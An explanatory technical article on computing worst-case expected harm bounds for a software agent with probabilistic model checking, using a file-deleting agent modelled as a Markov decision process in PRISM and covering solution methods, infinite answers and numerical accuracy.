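# Worst-Case Expected Harm Guarantees for Agents from Probabilistic Model Checking

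## What is a worst-case expected harm guarantee?

A worst-case expected harm guarantee is an upper limit on the expected harm from a software agent, whatever its user decides, provided the model used to calculate it is right. The limit comes from probabilistic model checking, which uses a mathematical model of a system to compute the probability of an outcome or the expected amount of some quantity. The model lists the states the system can be in and the ways it can move between them. Some moves happen at random, with stated probabilities. The model leaves other moves open, listing the possibilities without giving them probabilities. Engineers have used the technique mostly on communication protocols, randomised algorithms and machines with parts that fail, but it applies equally to an agent that does jobs for a user. For such an agent, the quantity is harm and the open moves are the user's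 decisions, so the limit is the highest expected harm over every way the user might decide.

### An agent that deletes old files

Suppose an agent is asked to clear old files from a shared drive. It first drafts a deletion plan. With probability 0.9 the plan is good and lists only files that nobody needs. With probability 0.1 it is bad and includes files that people still use. The user reviews the plan and then approves it, cancels the job or asks for a revision. If the user asks for a revision, the agent drafts a new plan from scratch, which is again good with probability 0.9 regardless of what came before. Approving a bad plan causes 10 units of harm, and nothing else causes any.

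The model needs four states: the agent is drafting, a good plan is under review, a bad plan is under review, or the job is done. The quality of a draft is random. The user's decision is a nondeterministic choice, which means that the model assigns it no probabilities and the analysis has to consider every way of making it. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, lists several things such a choice can represent: a component with unknown behaviour, the order in which parallel processes take turns, or a part of the system too complicated to describe in detail. The agent's user is a component with unknown behaviour.

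A model that leaves no choices open is a Markov chain. It has a set of states, an initial state and, for each pair of states s and s′, a probability P(s, s′) of moving from s to s′, where the probabilities out of each state sum to 1. A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds a choice before each random move. Every state s has a non-empty set A(s) of available actions. Someone or something chooses an action a from that set, and the next state is then s′ with probability δ(s, a)(s′). In the example's drafting state, the only available action is to draft, and δ gives probability 0.9 to "good plan" and 0.1 to "bad plan". In both review states, the available actions are approve, revise and cancel, and each leads to one particular state with certainty. A Markov chain is an MDP with a single action in every state.

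Harm enters as a harm cost, a non-negative number on a state or on an action taken in a state. The example has one entry that is not zero, r(bad plan, approve) = 10. (Why 10, and in what unit, is a question of its own.) The total harm of a run that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, is the sum

H = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + …

### Strategies, and the two extremes

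H does not yet have an expected value, because the MDP does not specify how often the user approves. Defining one requires a strategy, which is a rule that settles every nondeterministic choice and may use the whole history of the run. Formally, a strategy is a function σ that maps each finite history to a probability distribution over the actions available in that history's last state. Strategies are also called adversaries, schedulers or policies.

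"Approve every plan" and "toss a coin between approving and cancelling" are both strategies. Another is "send the first draft back if it is good, and approve everything else", which needs memory because it treats a good plan differently at the first review than at the second.

Fixing a strategy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Under "approve every plan" the chain moves from drafting to a good plan with probability 0.9 or to a bad plan with probability 0.1, and from either of them to the end with probability 1. The expected harm is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. For strategies with memory the construction takes more care. Forejt and colleagues make each state of the new chain a complete history ρ. The probability of extending ρ by an action a and a next state s is

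σ(ρ)(a) × δ(last(ρ), a)(s),

which is the probability that the strategy picks a, times the probability that a then leads to s. This chain has infinitely many states, but when the strategy needs only a limited memory, a finite chain does the same work. For the user who returns a good first draft, one extra bit is enough to record whether a draft is the first or the second. With probability 0.1 the first draft is bad, the user approves it and the harm is 10. With probability 0.9 the first draft is good and goes back, and the user then approves the second draft whatever its quality, at an expected harm of 1. The total is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

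The same agent thus has an expected harm of 1 with one user and 1.9 with another, and with a user who always cancels it has none. Write E_σ[H] for the expected total harm in the Markov chain that σ produces. The two extremes are

best-case expected harm = inf_σ E_σ[H]

worst-case expected harm = sup_σ E_σ[H]

where σ ranges over all allowed strategies. The supremum is the smallest number that no strategy exceeds, and the infimum is the largest number that no strategy falls below. The definitions use these in place of "maximum" and "minimum" because there are infinitely many strategies, and in some models they come ever closer to an extreme without reaching it. In the example the best case is 0 and the worst case is 10, the latter from a user who keeps asking for revisions until a bad plan turns up and then approves it.

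By default, the "allowed" strategies in these definitions include every possible strategy, even those no real user could follow. The user just described, for example, has to recognise a bad plan on sight. An analyst can restrict the set of strategies, which either lowers the worst case or leaves it unchanged, but the restriction then becomes another assumption behind the bound.

### What a model checker takes in and gives out

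A model checker is a program with two inputs, a model and a property to check against it. The two tools that come up most often in this field are PRISM and Storm, both free to use. An overview from PRISM (2024) puts the start of that tool's development in Birmingham in 1998 and its first public release in 2001, and counts more than 400 case studies since. Storm is younger. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, describe five years of development before its open-source release in 2017. Both tools are still in active development, with Storm at version 1.13.0 since May 2026, and both read models in the PRISM language. In that language the file-deleting agent looks like this:

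```
mdp

module review
  // 0 = drafting, 1 = good plan, 2 = bad plan, 3 = done
  s : [0..3] init 0;

  [draft]   s=0        -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [approve] s=1 | s=2  -> (s'=3);
  [revise]  s=1 | s=2  -> (s'=0);
  [cancel]  s=1 | s=2  -> (s'=3);
  [stop]    s=3        -> true;
endmodule

rewards "harm"
  [approve] s=2 : 10;
endrewards

label "done" = s=3;
```

Each line with an arrow is a command. The name in square brackets is the action, the condition before the arrow determines when the action is available, and the part after the arrow gives the new value of s, with probabilities if several values are possible. In states 1 and 2, three commands are available at once, which in an MDP creates a nondeterministic choice.

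The keyword at the top therefore greatly affects the result. With "dtmc" (discrete-time Markov chain) in place of "mdp", PRISM would issue a warning and then choose among the three commands at random, each with probability 1/3. The file would then describe a user who acts at random at every review, and the expected harm would be 0.5, one-twentieth of the worst case over all users.

The block headed "rewards" holds the harm costs. As PRISM's *Costs and rewards* explains, the tool follows the classical MDP literature in using the word "rewards" for all such numbers, whether they stand for something good or something bad. The query for the worst case is

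`R{"harm"}max=? [ C ]`

Here R means an expected value, "max=?" means the highest one over all strategies, and C means the total accumulated over the whole run. Replacing "max=?" with "min=?" gives the best case. PRISM has fully supported total-reward queries of this kind since version 4.11, released on 9 October 2026.

A more obvious query, `R{"harm"}max=? [ F "done" ]`, for the harm that accumulates until the job is done, returns infinity on this model. According to PRISM's manual page *Reward-based properties*, the F form counts the total as infinite whenever the probability of reaching the target is less than 1, and a job never reaches "done" if the user keeps asking for revisions forever. That run does no harm, so the infinite answer is an artefact of the query. The C form can also return infinity, but it does so when the total itself grows without limit. In *Rewards & Properties Expressions*,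 Sarwar (2024) asked on PRISM's forum why a count of lane changes by a self-driving car kept coming out infinite, and Dave Parker, a PRISM developer, replied that some strategy must be repeating the lane change endlessly. In the file-deletion model, the only harmful action ends the job, so no strategy can add its harm twice.

The user can ask the tool for a true-or-false verdict instead of a number. In the example, `R{"harm"}<=10 [ C ]` is true, but it would be false with a limit of 5. Hensel and colleagues add a third possible result, running out of time or memory. A verdict is only as reliable as the program's implementation, and a numerical answer also has limited precision.

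The tools can also output a strategy that produces the extreme value. For properties where the best choice depends only on the current state, PRISM's *Adversaries* describes the output as a Markov chain that keeps a single choice in each state of the MDP. For the file-deleting agent, that chain keeps "revise" for a good plan and "approve" for a bad one. A designer can see from the chain which choices produce the 10, and might then limit the number of revisions. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a normal part of the work, extracting a strategy, building the Markov chain it induces and querying that chain further.

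Properties about probabilities use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Its central operator, P, bounds the probability that a run behaves in some way, such as eventually reaching a given state (F), reaching it within k steps, or staying in one set of states until it enters another (U). In an MDP, the bound must hold under every strategy. The formula `P>=1 [ F "done" ]` means that the job is certain to finish. It is false in the example because of the user who never stops revising. The original PCTL covers only probabilities, and the R operator for expected totals was added later.

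Ordinary model checking, without probabilities, dates from the early 1980s. Three of its main contributors, Edmund Clarke, E. Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis, received the Turing Award in 2007. In 1985 Moshe Vardi studied programs that mix random steps with choices left open. He asked whether a requirement holds with probability 1 under every scheduler, the part of an operating system or network that decides which process moves next. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published PCTL, a logic for Markov chains, in 1994, and a year later Andrea Bianco and Luca de Alfaro extended it to probabilistic systems that also have open choices. Probabilistic model checking has therefore considered all strategies from the start. It first did so to deal with schedulers, but the mathematics is the same when a person makes the choices.

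### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, if the model describes the agent and its surroundings correctly, E_σ[H] ≤ B for every allowed strategy σ, where B is the worst-case expected harm in the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines verification in the same way, so that an MDP satisfies a bound on an expected total only if the bound holds under all strategies. The paper distinguishes this from strategy synthesis, which finds one strategy that meets the bound. Synthesis suits a designer who controls the open choices, such as a robot's route through a building. The best-case figure of 0 is little use to a designer who has no control over the users, because it shows only that some way of using the agent is harmless.

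An average from tests is weaker than a worst-case guarantee. Testers who approve every plan would record a mean harm of about 1 per run over a thousand runs. This estimates E_σ[H] for only one σ, the testers' habit of approving every plan. Another ten thousand runs would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't cover a user who returns good plans and approves bad ones, for whom the expected harm is ten times as high.

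The guarantee also does not limit the harm of a single run. If the "revise" command is removed from the model, so that the user can only approve or cancel, the worst-case expected harm drops to 0.1 × 10 = 1, but a user who approves everything still suffers a harm of 10 in one run out of ten. In the original model, the worst run and the worst-case expectation both come to 10 only because unlimited revisions let a user keep revising until a bad plan appears, which eventually happens with probability 1.

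A query of the form `Pmax=? [ F … ]` computes the maximum probability of a bad event, which also differs from the worst-case expected harm. The two are proportional only when the harm can occur at most once and always has the same size. Suppose the agent works through ten folders in a session, with a separate plan for each and no revisions. For a user who approves everything, the probability of at least one bad deletion is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, while the expected harm is 10. With a hundred folders, the probability is close to its maximum of 1, while the expected harm is 100.

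A strategy that gives the highest or lowest value for one question may not do so for another. Volk and colleagues show this with Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The players' only choice is which fruit to take when the die shows a basket. Depending on how they choose, the expected length of the game lies between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds. The strategy with the best chance of winning, 0.63, collects all of one particular fruit with probability 0.77, whereas a strategy aimed only at that fruit does so with probability 0.91. Similarly, a bound on one kind of harm from an agent does not carry over to another, so each kind needs its own query.

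The guarantee requires the model's states, actions, probabilities and harm values all to be accurate, which is a strong condition. In the version without revisions, the bound is 1, assuming the agent drafts a bad plan one time in ten. If the real agent does so one time in five, the true worst case is 2, and the bound is false even though the model checker made no mistake. If the real interface also lets users edit a plan by hand before approving it, the model has no action for that, and the bound does not cover users who do it.

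## How are the best and worst expected outcomes computed?

The worst user in the file-deletion example is easy to spot by eye, but a model with a million states is too large for that. Model checkers instead write one equation for each state, relating the expected harm from that state to the expected harm from the states that can follow it, and then solve the equations together.

### One equation per state

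Let V(s) be the worst-case expected harm from state s onwards. A run from s begins with some action a, which adds the harm cost r(s, a). The next state s′ is then random, and the harm still to come from s′ is at most V(s′) on average. Taking the most harmful first action gives

V(s) = max over a in A(s) of [ r(s, a) + Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all next states s′. With "min" in place of "max", the same equation describes the best case. These are the optimality equations, or Bellman equations, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

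For the file-deleting agent, write x for the worst-case expected harm while the agent is drafting, g for the same quantity when a good plan is under review, and b when a bad plan is. At a good plan the user can approve or cancel, which does no harm, or ask for a revision, which leads back to drafting and so is worth x. At a bad plan, approving costs 10. The equations are

g = max(0, x)

b = max(10, x)

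x = 0.9g + 0.1b = 0.9 max(x, 0) + 0.1 max(10, x).

If x is between 0 and 10, the last line becomes x = 0.9x + 1, and the only solution is 10. If x is greater than 10, the line becomes x = x, which is true for every such number. So 10, 11, 50 and even infinity all solve the equation, and the right answer is the smallest solution, 10.

The best-case equation, y = 0.9 min(y, 0) + 0.1 min(10, y, 0), does not have this problem. For any nonnegative y, the right-hand side is 0, so the best-case expected harm is 0.

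### Why the smallest solution is the right one

The equations still hold if the worst case is wrongly set to 50 in the drafting state and both review states, because asking for a revision always leads to another state with the value 50. No action ever does 50 units of harm, and each state's value is justified only by the value of the next. Drafting and revising form an end component, a set of states and actions within which some strategy can keep the run forever, and staying in this one adds no harm.

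To rule out such solutions, let Vₙ(s) be the worst-case expected harm over the first n steps from s. Then V₀ is 0 everywhere, and putting Vₙ into the right-hand side of the optimality equations gives Vₙ₊₁. Harm is never negative, so Vₙ never decreases as n grows, and its limit is the worst-case total V. Any non-negative solution U is at least as large as V₀ in every state. If U is at least as large as Vₙ, it is also at least as large as Vₙ₊₁, because larger inputs to the right-hand side never produce a smaller output, and the input U produces U itself. So U is at least as large as every Vₙ, and therefore at least as large as V.

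Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Total Expected Rewards in Markov Decision Processes as Least Fixed Points*, prove that the least non-negative solution is the correct value for both the best and worst cases, even in models with infinitely many states or infinite harm costs. For the worst case, maximising over strategies and letting n grow give the same result in either order. This cannot be assumed when minimising for the best case, so the proof uses the least solution to build a strategy and then shows that the strategy attains that value.

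The same reasoning gives a quick test for a proposed upper bound. If substituting the numbers U into the right-hand side gives nothing larger than U in any state, then U is at least as large as the true worst case. The value 10 in the three unfinished states, with 0 for "done", passes. So does 50, though it is a loose bound. The value 5 fails in the bad-plan state, where approving alone contributes 10 to the right-hand side.

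### When the worst user needs no memory

In a finite MDP, the search for the worst strategy can leave out strategies that use the history or choose randomly. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues point out in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2026) that, for expected totals, some strategy that always makes the same choice in the same state attains the extreme value. There are finitely many such strategies, so the supremum is a maximum whenever it is finite.

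In the example, the user has three options for each of the two kinds of plan, which gives nine combinations of choices. In six of them, the user cancels bad plans or sends them back, so there is no harm. In two, the user approves bad plans and either approves or cancels good ones, which ends the job, and the expected harm is 1. In the ninth, the user approves bad plans and sends back good ones, and the expected harm is 10. Listing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because three options in each of 20 review states give about 3.5 billion combinations.

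The result depends on the model being finite. Batz and colleagues give an infinite model in which the user can continue or stop, and stopping incurs a harm that grows with each step taken. The harm can exceed any finite bound if the user stops late enough, so the supremum is infinite. No strategy attains it, because stopping at any given step yields only finite harm and never stopping yields none. For the best case, an optimal strategy without memory always exists, even in their infinite models.

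Memory also matters when the query has a deadline. For example, if the interface allows at most k revisions, the worst-case user sends good plans back while revisions remain, so the user must know how many are left. If the model's state includes that number, the user's choice again depends only on the current state.

Write W(k) for the worst-case expected harm at the start of a draft with k revisions left. With none left, W(0) = 0.1 × 10 = 1. With k left, a bad plan still does its 10 units of harm, and a good one goes back to drafting with k − 1 left. So

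W(k) = 1 + 0.9 W(k − 1) = 10(1 − 0.9^(k+1)).

This gives a worst case of 1.9 for one revision and 2.71 for two. A designer who wants to keep the worst case below 5 can allow five revisions (4.69) but not six (5.22).

### Three ways to solve the equations

Value iteration computes the values Vₙ in turn. It starts with 0 in every state and repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand sides. In the example the bad-plan state reaches 10 in the first round. The drafting state rises to 1 in the second round, 1.9 in the fourth and 2.71 in the sixth. These are the revision-limit values again, because six rounds look six steps ahead, which is enough for three drafts and three reviews. After 2n rounds the drafting value is 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ), so it takes 132 rounds to come within 0.01 of the answer, and no finite number of rounds reaches it exactly. (Deciding when to stop is a problem in its own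 right.)

Each round takes little computation. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, it takes on the order of |A||S|² operations for |S| states and |A| actions, and fewer when each action has only a few possible outcomes. But Hartmanns and colleagues note that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the model. A variant called Gauss–Seidel uses each new value as soon as it is available instead of waiting for the next round. If it updates the review states before the drafting state, it needs 66 rounds in the example instead of 132.

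Policy iteration starts with any strategy that ignores history, calculates the expected harm from every state under it, and then checks each state for an action that would do better. For the worst case, suppose it starts with "approve everything". The expected harm is then 1 while drafting, 0 at a good plan and 10 at a bad one. Sending back a good plan leads to drafting, where the expected harm is 1, so sending back replaces approval there. Approval remains the most harmful choice at a bad plan. Under the new strategy, the drafting value x satisfies x = 0.9x + 1, so all three values are 10. No other action would increase the expected harm, so the method stops with the exact answer after evaluating two strategies.

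Policy iteration evaluates each strategy by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) found that exact policy iteration was practical only for small problems, because the work in Gaussian elimination grows with the cube of the number of states, so ten times as many states takes about a thousand times as much work. Many tools therefore evaluate each strategy approximately. Policy iteration usually evaluates only a small number of strategies, but that number can be exponential in the worst case.

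Linear programming treats the problem as one of finding the lowest valid upper bound. It has a variable for each state and a constraint for each action, and for the worst case it minimises the sum of the variables. In the example it minimises x + g + b subject to

x ≥ 0.9g + 0.1b, g ≥ 0, g ≥ x, b ≥ 10, b ≥ x.

The constraints are the upper-bound test written as inequalities, and the lowest values that satisfy them are x = g = b = 10. For the best case, the inequalities are reversed and the program maximises, which can give the wrong answer. If a user can only wait forever without doing harm or do 10 units of harm, the constraints are y ≤ y and y ≤ 10, and the program returns 10 instead of 0. A tool avoids this by first identifying the states from which some strategy can avoid all harm, and fixing their values at 0.

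Linear programming is the only one of these methods with a known polynomial limit on its running time. However, *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) described the algorithms that achieve this limit as impractical for most MDPs.

### How large a model can be

For their 2011 tutorial, Forejt and colleagues timed value iteration, Gauss–Seidel and policy iteration on eight problems, using a 2.53 GHz machine with 8 GB of memory. The problems asked for probabilities instead of expected totals, but the calculation is nearly the same. Four of them give the range:

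| Model | States | Value iteration | Gauss–Seidel | Policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised agreement protocol | 166,016 | 637.6 s | 336.5 s | 533.3 s |
| Shared network channel | 1,460,287 | 3.53 s | 2.44 s | 5.68 s |
| Wireless network | 1,591,710 | 2.34 s | 0.97 s | 2.58 s |
| Network address assignment | 1,870,338 | 16.6 s | 14.4 s | 24.8 s |

The smallest of these models, the agreement protocol, took by far the longest. Value iteration needed 90,861 rounds for it, compared with 345 for address assignment, which has eleven times as many states. The number of states is therefore a poor predictor of running time unless one also knows how slowly the values converge. Gauss–Seidel was the fastest method on all eight problems. The tutorial gives no times for linear programming, which did not scale to models of this size.

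Hartmanns and colleagues repeated the comparison with current tools and solvers. They chose 80 problems, 45 of them about expected totals, and allowed 15 minutes for each on four processor cores with 16 GB of memory. Storm's basic value iteration solved 74 correctly, got five wrong and failed to finish one. The best linear programming solver, the commercial Gurobi, solved 47 correctly in its default setup, got one wrong and produced no result for the other 32. The exact solver Z3 finished one problem. Policy iteration with exact arithmetic solved 27, and about 50 once the tool split each model into parts and solved them in order, starting from the end. This splitting suits an agent with a revision limit, because the limit leaves the model with no loops before "done", so a single backward pass gives the exact answer.

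These results support value iteration as a default, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe it as the most common choice in tools, but they don't settle which method suits a particular model. On 200 numerically difficult models from a system that monitors risk at run time, value iteration did clearly worse than the other two methods. Its speed also depends on the order in which a program stores the states, and a random order made it two to eight times slower.

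Memory is a separate limit, because these experiments store every state and transition. A tool can sometimes avoid this by using a decision diagram, which stores repeated structure only once. Volk and colleagues stored the 44,954 transitions of the Orchard board game, which has 22,469 states, in a diagram of 946 nodes.

### When the answer is infinite

Now suppose that each revision costs 0.2 units of harm, for the time it wastes. The drafting equation becomes

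x = 0.9 max(0, x + 0.2) + 0.1 max(10, x + 0.2).

When x is below 9.8, the equation reduces to x = 0.9x + 1.18, but its solution is 11.8, which is outside that range. When x is 9.8 or more, the equation reduces to x = x + 0.2, which no finite number satisfies, so the worst-case expected harm is infinite. The figure of 11.8 is the expected harm from a user who sends back every good plan and approves the first bad one, which causes 10 units of harm after an average of nine revisions. A user who sends back every plan never causes those 10 units, but each revision adds 0.2, so the total grows without limit.

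In a finite MDP, the worst-case expected harm is infinite exactly when the run can reach an end component containing an action with a positive harm cost. A tool can check this from the model's graph alone, before any numerical work. Without this check, value iteration would produce ever-larger values when the worst case is infinite.

An infinite answer may point to a real fault in the design, or it may come from counting small costs over an unrealistically long time. There are several ways to get a finite number, and they bound different things:

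| Change | Worst case in the example | What the number bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Interface allows at most two revisions | 3.05 | Total harm from the changed agent |
| Query counts only the first six steps | 3.20 | Harm in the first three reviews |
| Discount factor of 0.99 per step | 9.95 | A total in which later harm counts for less |
| Discount factor of 0.999 per step | 99.95 | The same, with slower discounting |
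| Average harm per step | 0.1 | The long-run rate of harm |
| Only users who finish with probability 1 | Infinite | Total harm from those users |

A revision limit in the interface changes the agent itself, so the bound still covers the whole run, whereas a step limit in the query only bounds harm up to that step. Either limit can change which user behavior is worst. With 18 or more revisions left, the most harmful response to a bad plan is to send it back, because the remaining revisions will do more harm than the deletion. With 17 or fewer left, approving the plan is the most harmful response. If the interface allows 100 revisions, the worst-case expected harm is about 26.6, most of it from wasted time.

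Discounting multiplies the harm in step n by λⁿ, for some λ below 1. The total is then always finite if the harm in each step is finite, and value iteration converges more predictably because each round multiplies the remaining error by at most λ. But in the table, raising λ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the answer by ten. The factor has a concrete meaning if the session really ends after each step with probability 1 − λ. Without such a reason for discounting, a discounted bound can understate the harm. In the original example with free revisions, a factor of 0.99 lowers the worst case from 10 to 8.40, although a patient user can still do the full 10 units of harm.

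The long-run average suits an agent that runs indefinitely and repeatedly does small amounts of harm. It is useless for measuring the harm from a single bad deletion, because that deletion's contribution to the average approaches zero as the run continues.

When harm is counted only until a goal is reached, PRISM treats a run that never reaches the goal as infinitely harmful. Its query for worst-case expected harm until "done" therefore returns infinity even when revisions cause no harm. The best case is infinite only if every strategy has a positive chance of never reaching the goal, and for the original agent it remains 0.

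An analyst can leave out the strategies that might miss the goal. If revisions do no harm, this restores the answer of 10, since the worst user finishes with probability 1. If each revision does 0.2 units of harm, it doesn't help, because a user can ask for a million revisions and then cancel. That user is certain to finish and does 200,000 units of harm, and a user who asks for more revisions can always do more. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) also object, in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, that a result about strategies that are certain to reach the goal doesn't establish the worst case if other strategies can miss it.

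Their alternative is to compute the expected harm given that the run reaches the goal. This allows strategies that only sometimes reach it, but the calculation is much harder. In one of their examples, half the runs incur a harm of r and go straight to the goal. In the other half, the user can go to the goal at once or take a gamble that adds 1 unit of harm but fails half the time. The conditional expectation is highest when the user gambles r + 2 times and then goes to the goal. The worst user must therefore count the gambles, and the right number depends on r, which is incurred only in the other half of the runs. Even deciding whether the conditional maximum exceeds a given limit is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely.

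### Reading the worst strategy

Once the values are known, picking an action that attains the maximum in each state may not give the worst strategy. In the example, approving and revising a bad plan are both worth 10. If a program breaks the tie in favour of revising, it returns a strategy in which the user sends back every plan for ever, with an expected harm of 0.

Forejt and colleagues avoid the problem by recording choices during value iteration and replacing a recorded choice only when another action is strictly better. In the first round, approving a bad plan is worth 10 and revising it is worth 0, so the program records approval and keeps that choice when the two actions later tie. Policy iteration already has a strategy when it finishes, and it avoids the problem too if it changes choices only for a strict improvement. For the best-case total, any minimising action will do, even when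 actions tie.

In the correct strategy for the original example with free revisions, a dissatisfied user returns good plans until a bad one arrives, then approves it. In the Markov chain for this strategy, the bad plan arrives on the tenth draft on average, and within the first seven drafts slightly more than half the time. Whether any real user would behave like this depends on what users can see and want, which can't be determined from the strategy.

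In a large model, the strategy lists one choice for every state, which makes it far too long to read. Volk and colleagues tried to compress their winning strategy for Orchard into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the state. The first tree had 15 layers, partly because Storm had broken ties arbitrarily. They then added questions about which kind of fruit had the most pieces left, and searched for a winning strategy that would fit in a small tree. Within a minute they found a simple rule, which was to pick the most plentiful fruit and break ties in a fixed order. A reviewer looking for the cause of a high harm figure could use the same method to get a description of the strategy short enough to check against the product.

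Knowing how the failure happens also helps in choosing a repair. If the agent drafts a bad plan one time in twenty instead of one in ten, the worst case is still 10, because the user only has to wait longer for a bad plan. With a limit of two revisions, the same improvement lowers the worst case from 2.71 to 1.43.

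## How accurate is the number a model checker returns?

Ordinary value iteration starts at 0 and climbs towards the worst-case expected harm, so stopping early understates the harm. An agent that exceeds a harm limit could therefore pass the check. An underestimate would be cautious for other quantities, such as the lowest probability that a job succeeds. Rounding and programming errors can make the result even less accurate.

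### Stopping when the values barely change

In the file-deletion example, value iteration gives 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ) for the drafting state after accounting for n drafts, so it never quite reaches the exact value of 10. It usually stops when the largest change in any state's value falls below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, this happens at n = 45, where the value is about 9.913 and the error is 0.087, almost nine times the tolerance. A designer who set a harm limit of 9.95 would wrongly conclude that the agent meets it.

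The tutorial by Forejt and colleagues gives a milder example. With a tolerance of 0.001, value iteration stops after 23 rounds with an error of up to 0.00151 on a probability that is exactly 0.75. The tutorial warns that meeting the stopping test does not guarantee an answer within the tolerance.

In the example, value iteration's error grows as the agent becomes more reliable. If the agent drafts a bad plan with probability p, the remaining error is (1 − p)/p times the last change, which is 9 times for p = 0.1 and 999 times for p = 0.001. With p = 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.01, value iteration stops after looking two drafts ahead and returns 0.02, although the true worst case is still 10. Measuring each change relative to the current value helps only a little, since a relative tolerance of 1% gives about 0.92.

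Model checkers use much smaller tolerances by default, typically 10⁻⁶. Hartmanns and Kaminski point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) that the tolerance has no formal relation to the final error, although the error is within the tolerance on most case studies. Exceptions also occur outside artificial examples. In the benchmark study by Hartmanns and colleagues, Storm's ordinary value iteration got five problems wrong, and another model checker, mcsta, got seven wrong. An answer counted as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1%, a thousand times the tolerance.

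The same study includes a model of about 40 states designed to make value iteration fail. A player can move step by step along a chain, with a one-in-two chance at each step of falling back to the start, or jump to the end and win or lose on a coin toss. Moving step by step is better in almost every state, but value iteration stops before it has run enough rounds to detect the advantage. Both tools returned 0.500 for the highest winning probability, but the correct value is 2/3. If winning stood for a harmful event, that answer would understate the risk by a quarter.

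### Bounding the answer from both sides

Interval iteration runs a second value iteration that starts above the true answer and works down. The answer always lies between the two values, so the program can stop when the gap is small enough. If it returns the midpoint, the error is at most half the gap.

To see it work, suppose that one revision request in twenty fails and closes the job without harm. Substituting the values of the review states into the drafting equation leaves a single equation,

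x = 0.9 max(0, 0.95x) + 0.1 max(10, 0.95x),

which becomes x = 0.855x + 1 near the solution. The worst-case expected harm is therefore 1/0.145, or about 6.897. Starting from 0, the lower values are 1, 1.855, 2.586 and so on. Starting from 10, the upper values are 9.55, 9.165, 8.836 and so on. Each update multiplies the gap by 0.855, and after 45 updates on each side it is below 0.01.

For a probability, the upper sequence can always start safely at 1. Expected harm has no such fixed maximum, so the tool must first compute an upper bound from the model. Hartmanns and Kaminski note that the available method gives very high bounds, so the upper sequence can take many rounds to come down.

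### Why the upper bound can get stuck

In the original example, where revisions never fail, interval iteration does not finish. If the upper sequence starts at 100 in the three unfinished states, it stays at 100 while the lower sequence rises towards 10.

This happens because drafting and revising form an end component, so every number from 10 upwards solves the equations. The upper sequence stops at the first solution it reaches.

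The remedy is to collapse the end component into a single state. This is legitimate because a user inside it can reach any of its states with probability 1 and without harm, so all of them have the same worst-case value. The new state keeps only the actions that leave the component:

- approve a good plan, with harm 0
- cancel a good plan, with harm 0
- approve a bad plan, with harm 10
- cancel a bad plan, with harm 0.

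All four lead to "done", which has value 0, so the equation for the merged state is m = max(0, 0, 10, 0) = 10. One update takes the lower sequence from 0 to 10 and the upper sequence from 100 to 10. The two sequences now agree, so 10 is the answer for all three original states.

This step is unnecessary for an interface with a revision limit, because the user cannot keep revising forever. With at most two revisions, both sequences reach 2.71 after six rounds from any starting values, as long as the value of "done" stays at 0.

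### Cheaper upper bounds

Sound value iteration derives its upper bound from the same computation that produces the lower bound. It tracks both the harm so far and the probability that the run is still going. In the version with failing revisions, the probability that the job continues past 45 drafts is 0.855⁴⁵, or about 0.0009. The expected harm from any state is at most 10, so the harm still to come adds less than 0.009. The method finds a limit such as this 10 during the computation, so it needs no initial upper bound. The tool must still collapse end components, because a user who can revise forever may keep the run going with probability 1.

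Optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound and then checks it. It runs ordinary value iteration until the changes are small, adds a margin to the result to get the guess, and substitutes the guess into the optimality equations. If no value goes up, the guess is a valid upper bound. Otherwise the method continues, and if necessary goes back to ordinary value iteration with a smaller tolerance before guessing again.

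With failing revisions and a tolerance of 0.01, the first phase stops after 31 updates, at 6.843. Adding 0.01 gives a guess of 6.853, but substituting it gives 6.859, which is higher, so the guess fails. With a tolerance of 0.001, the first phase stops after 46 updates, at 6.8914. Adding 0.01 again gives a guess of 6.9014, and substituting it gives 6.9007, which is lower, so the guess passes. The true value therefore lies between 6.8914 and 6.9014. The method uses 48 updates, including the two checks, while interval iteration needs 90 for a gap of the same size.

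*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) presents a newer variant that guesses the value of one carefully chosen state. Whether the guess turns out too low or too high, it gives a bound on the value of every other state.

The saving is less clear on real benchmarks. Storm's interval and optimistic versions each solved 77 of the 80 problems, three more than ordinary value iteration. Ordinary value iteration was the fastest, but Hartmanns and colleagues found no clear winner among the three methods with guarantees. Switching between Storm and mcsta affected the running time about as much as switching methods. The number of wrong answers also depended on the tool:

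| Method | Wrong in Storm | Wrong in mcsta |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | 5 | 7 |
| Interval iteration | 0 | 12 |
| Sound value iteration | 0 | 13 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 0 | 2 |

In theory, the last three rows should contain only zeros. The study attributes the errors in mcsta at least partly to bugs in the code that collapses end components. In that tool, an analyst who chose interval iteration for its guarantee would have done worse than one who used the method without a guarantee.

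Hartmanns and Kaminski originally presented optimistic value iteration as needing no treatment of end components, but in the later benchmark study it failed to finish on several models until the tool collapsed their end components.

### Certificates

A certificate is extra output that lets a separate program check an answer without repeating the computation. This program can be much simpler than the model checker, and it catches wrong answers caused by a bug, a bad stopping rule or rounding.

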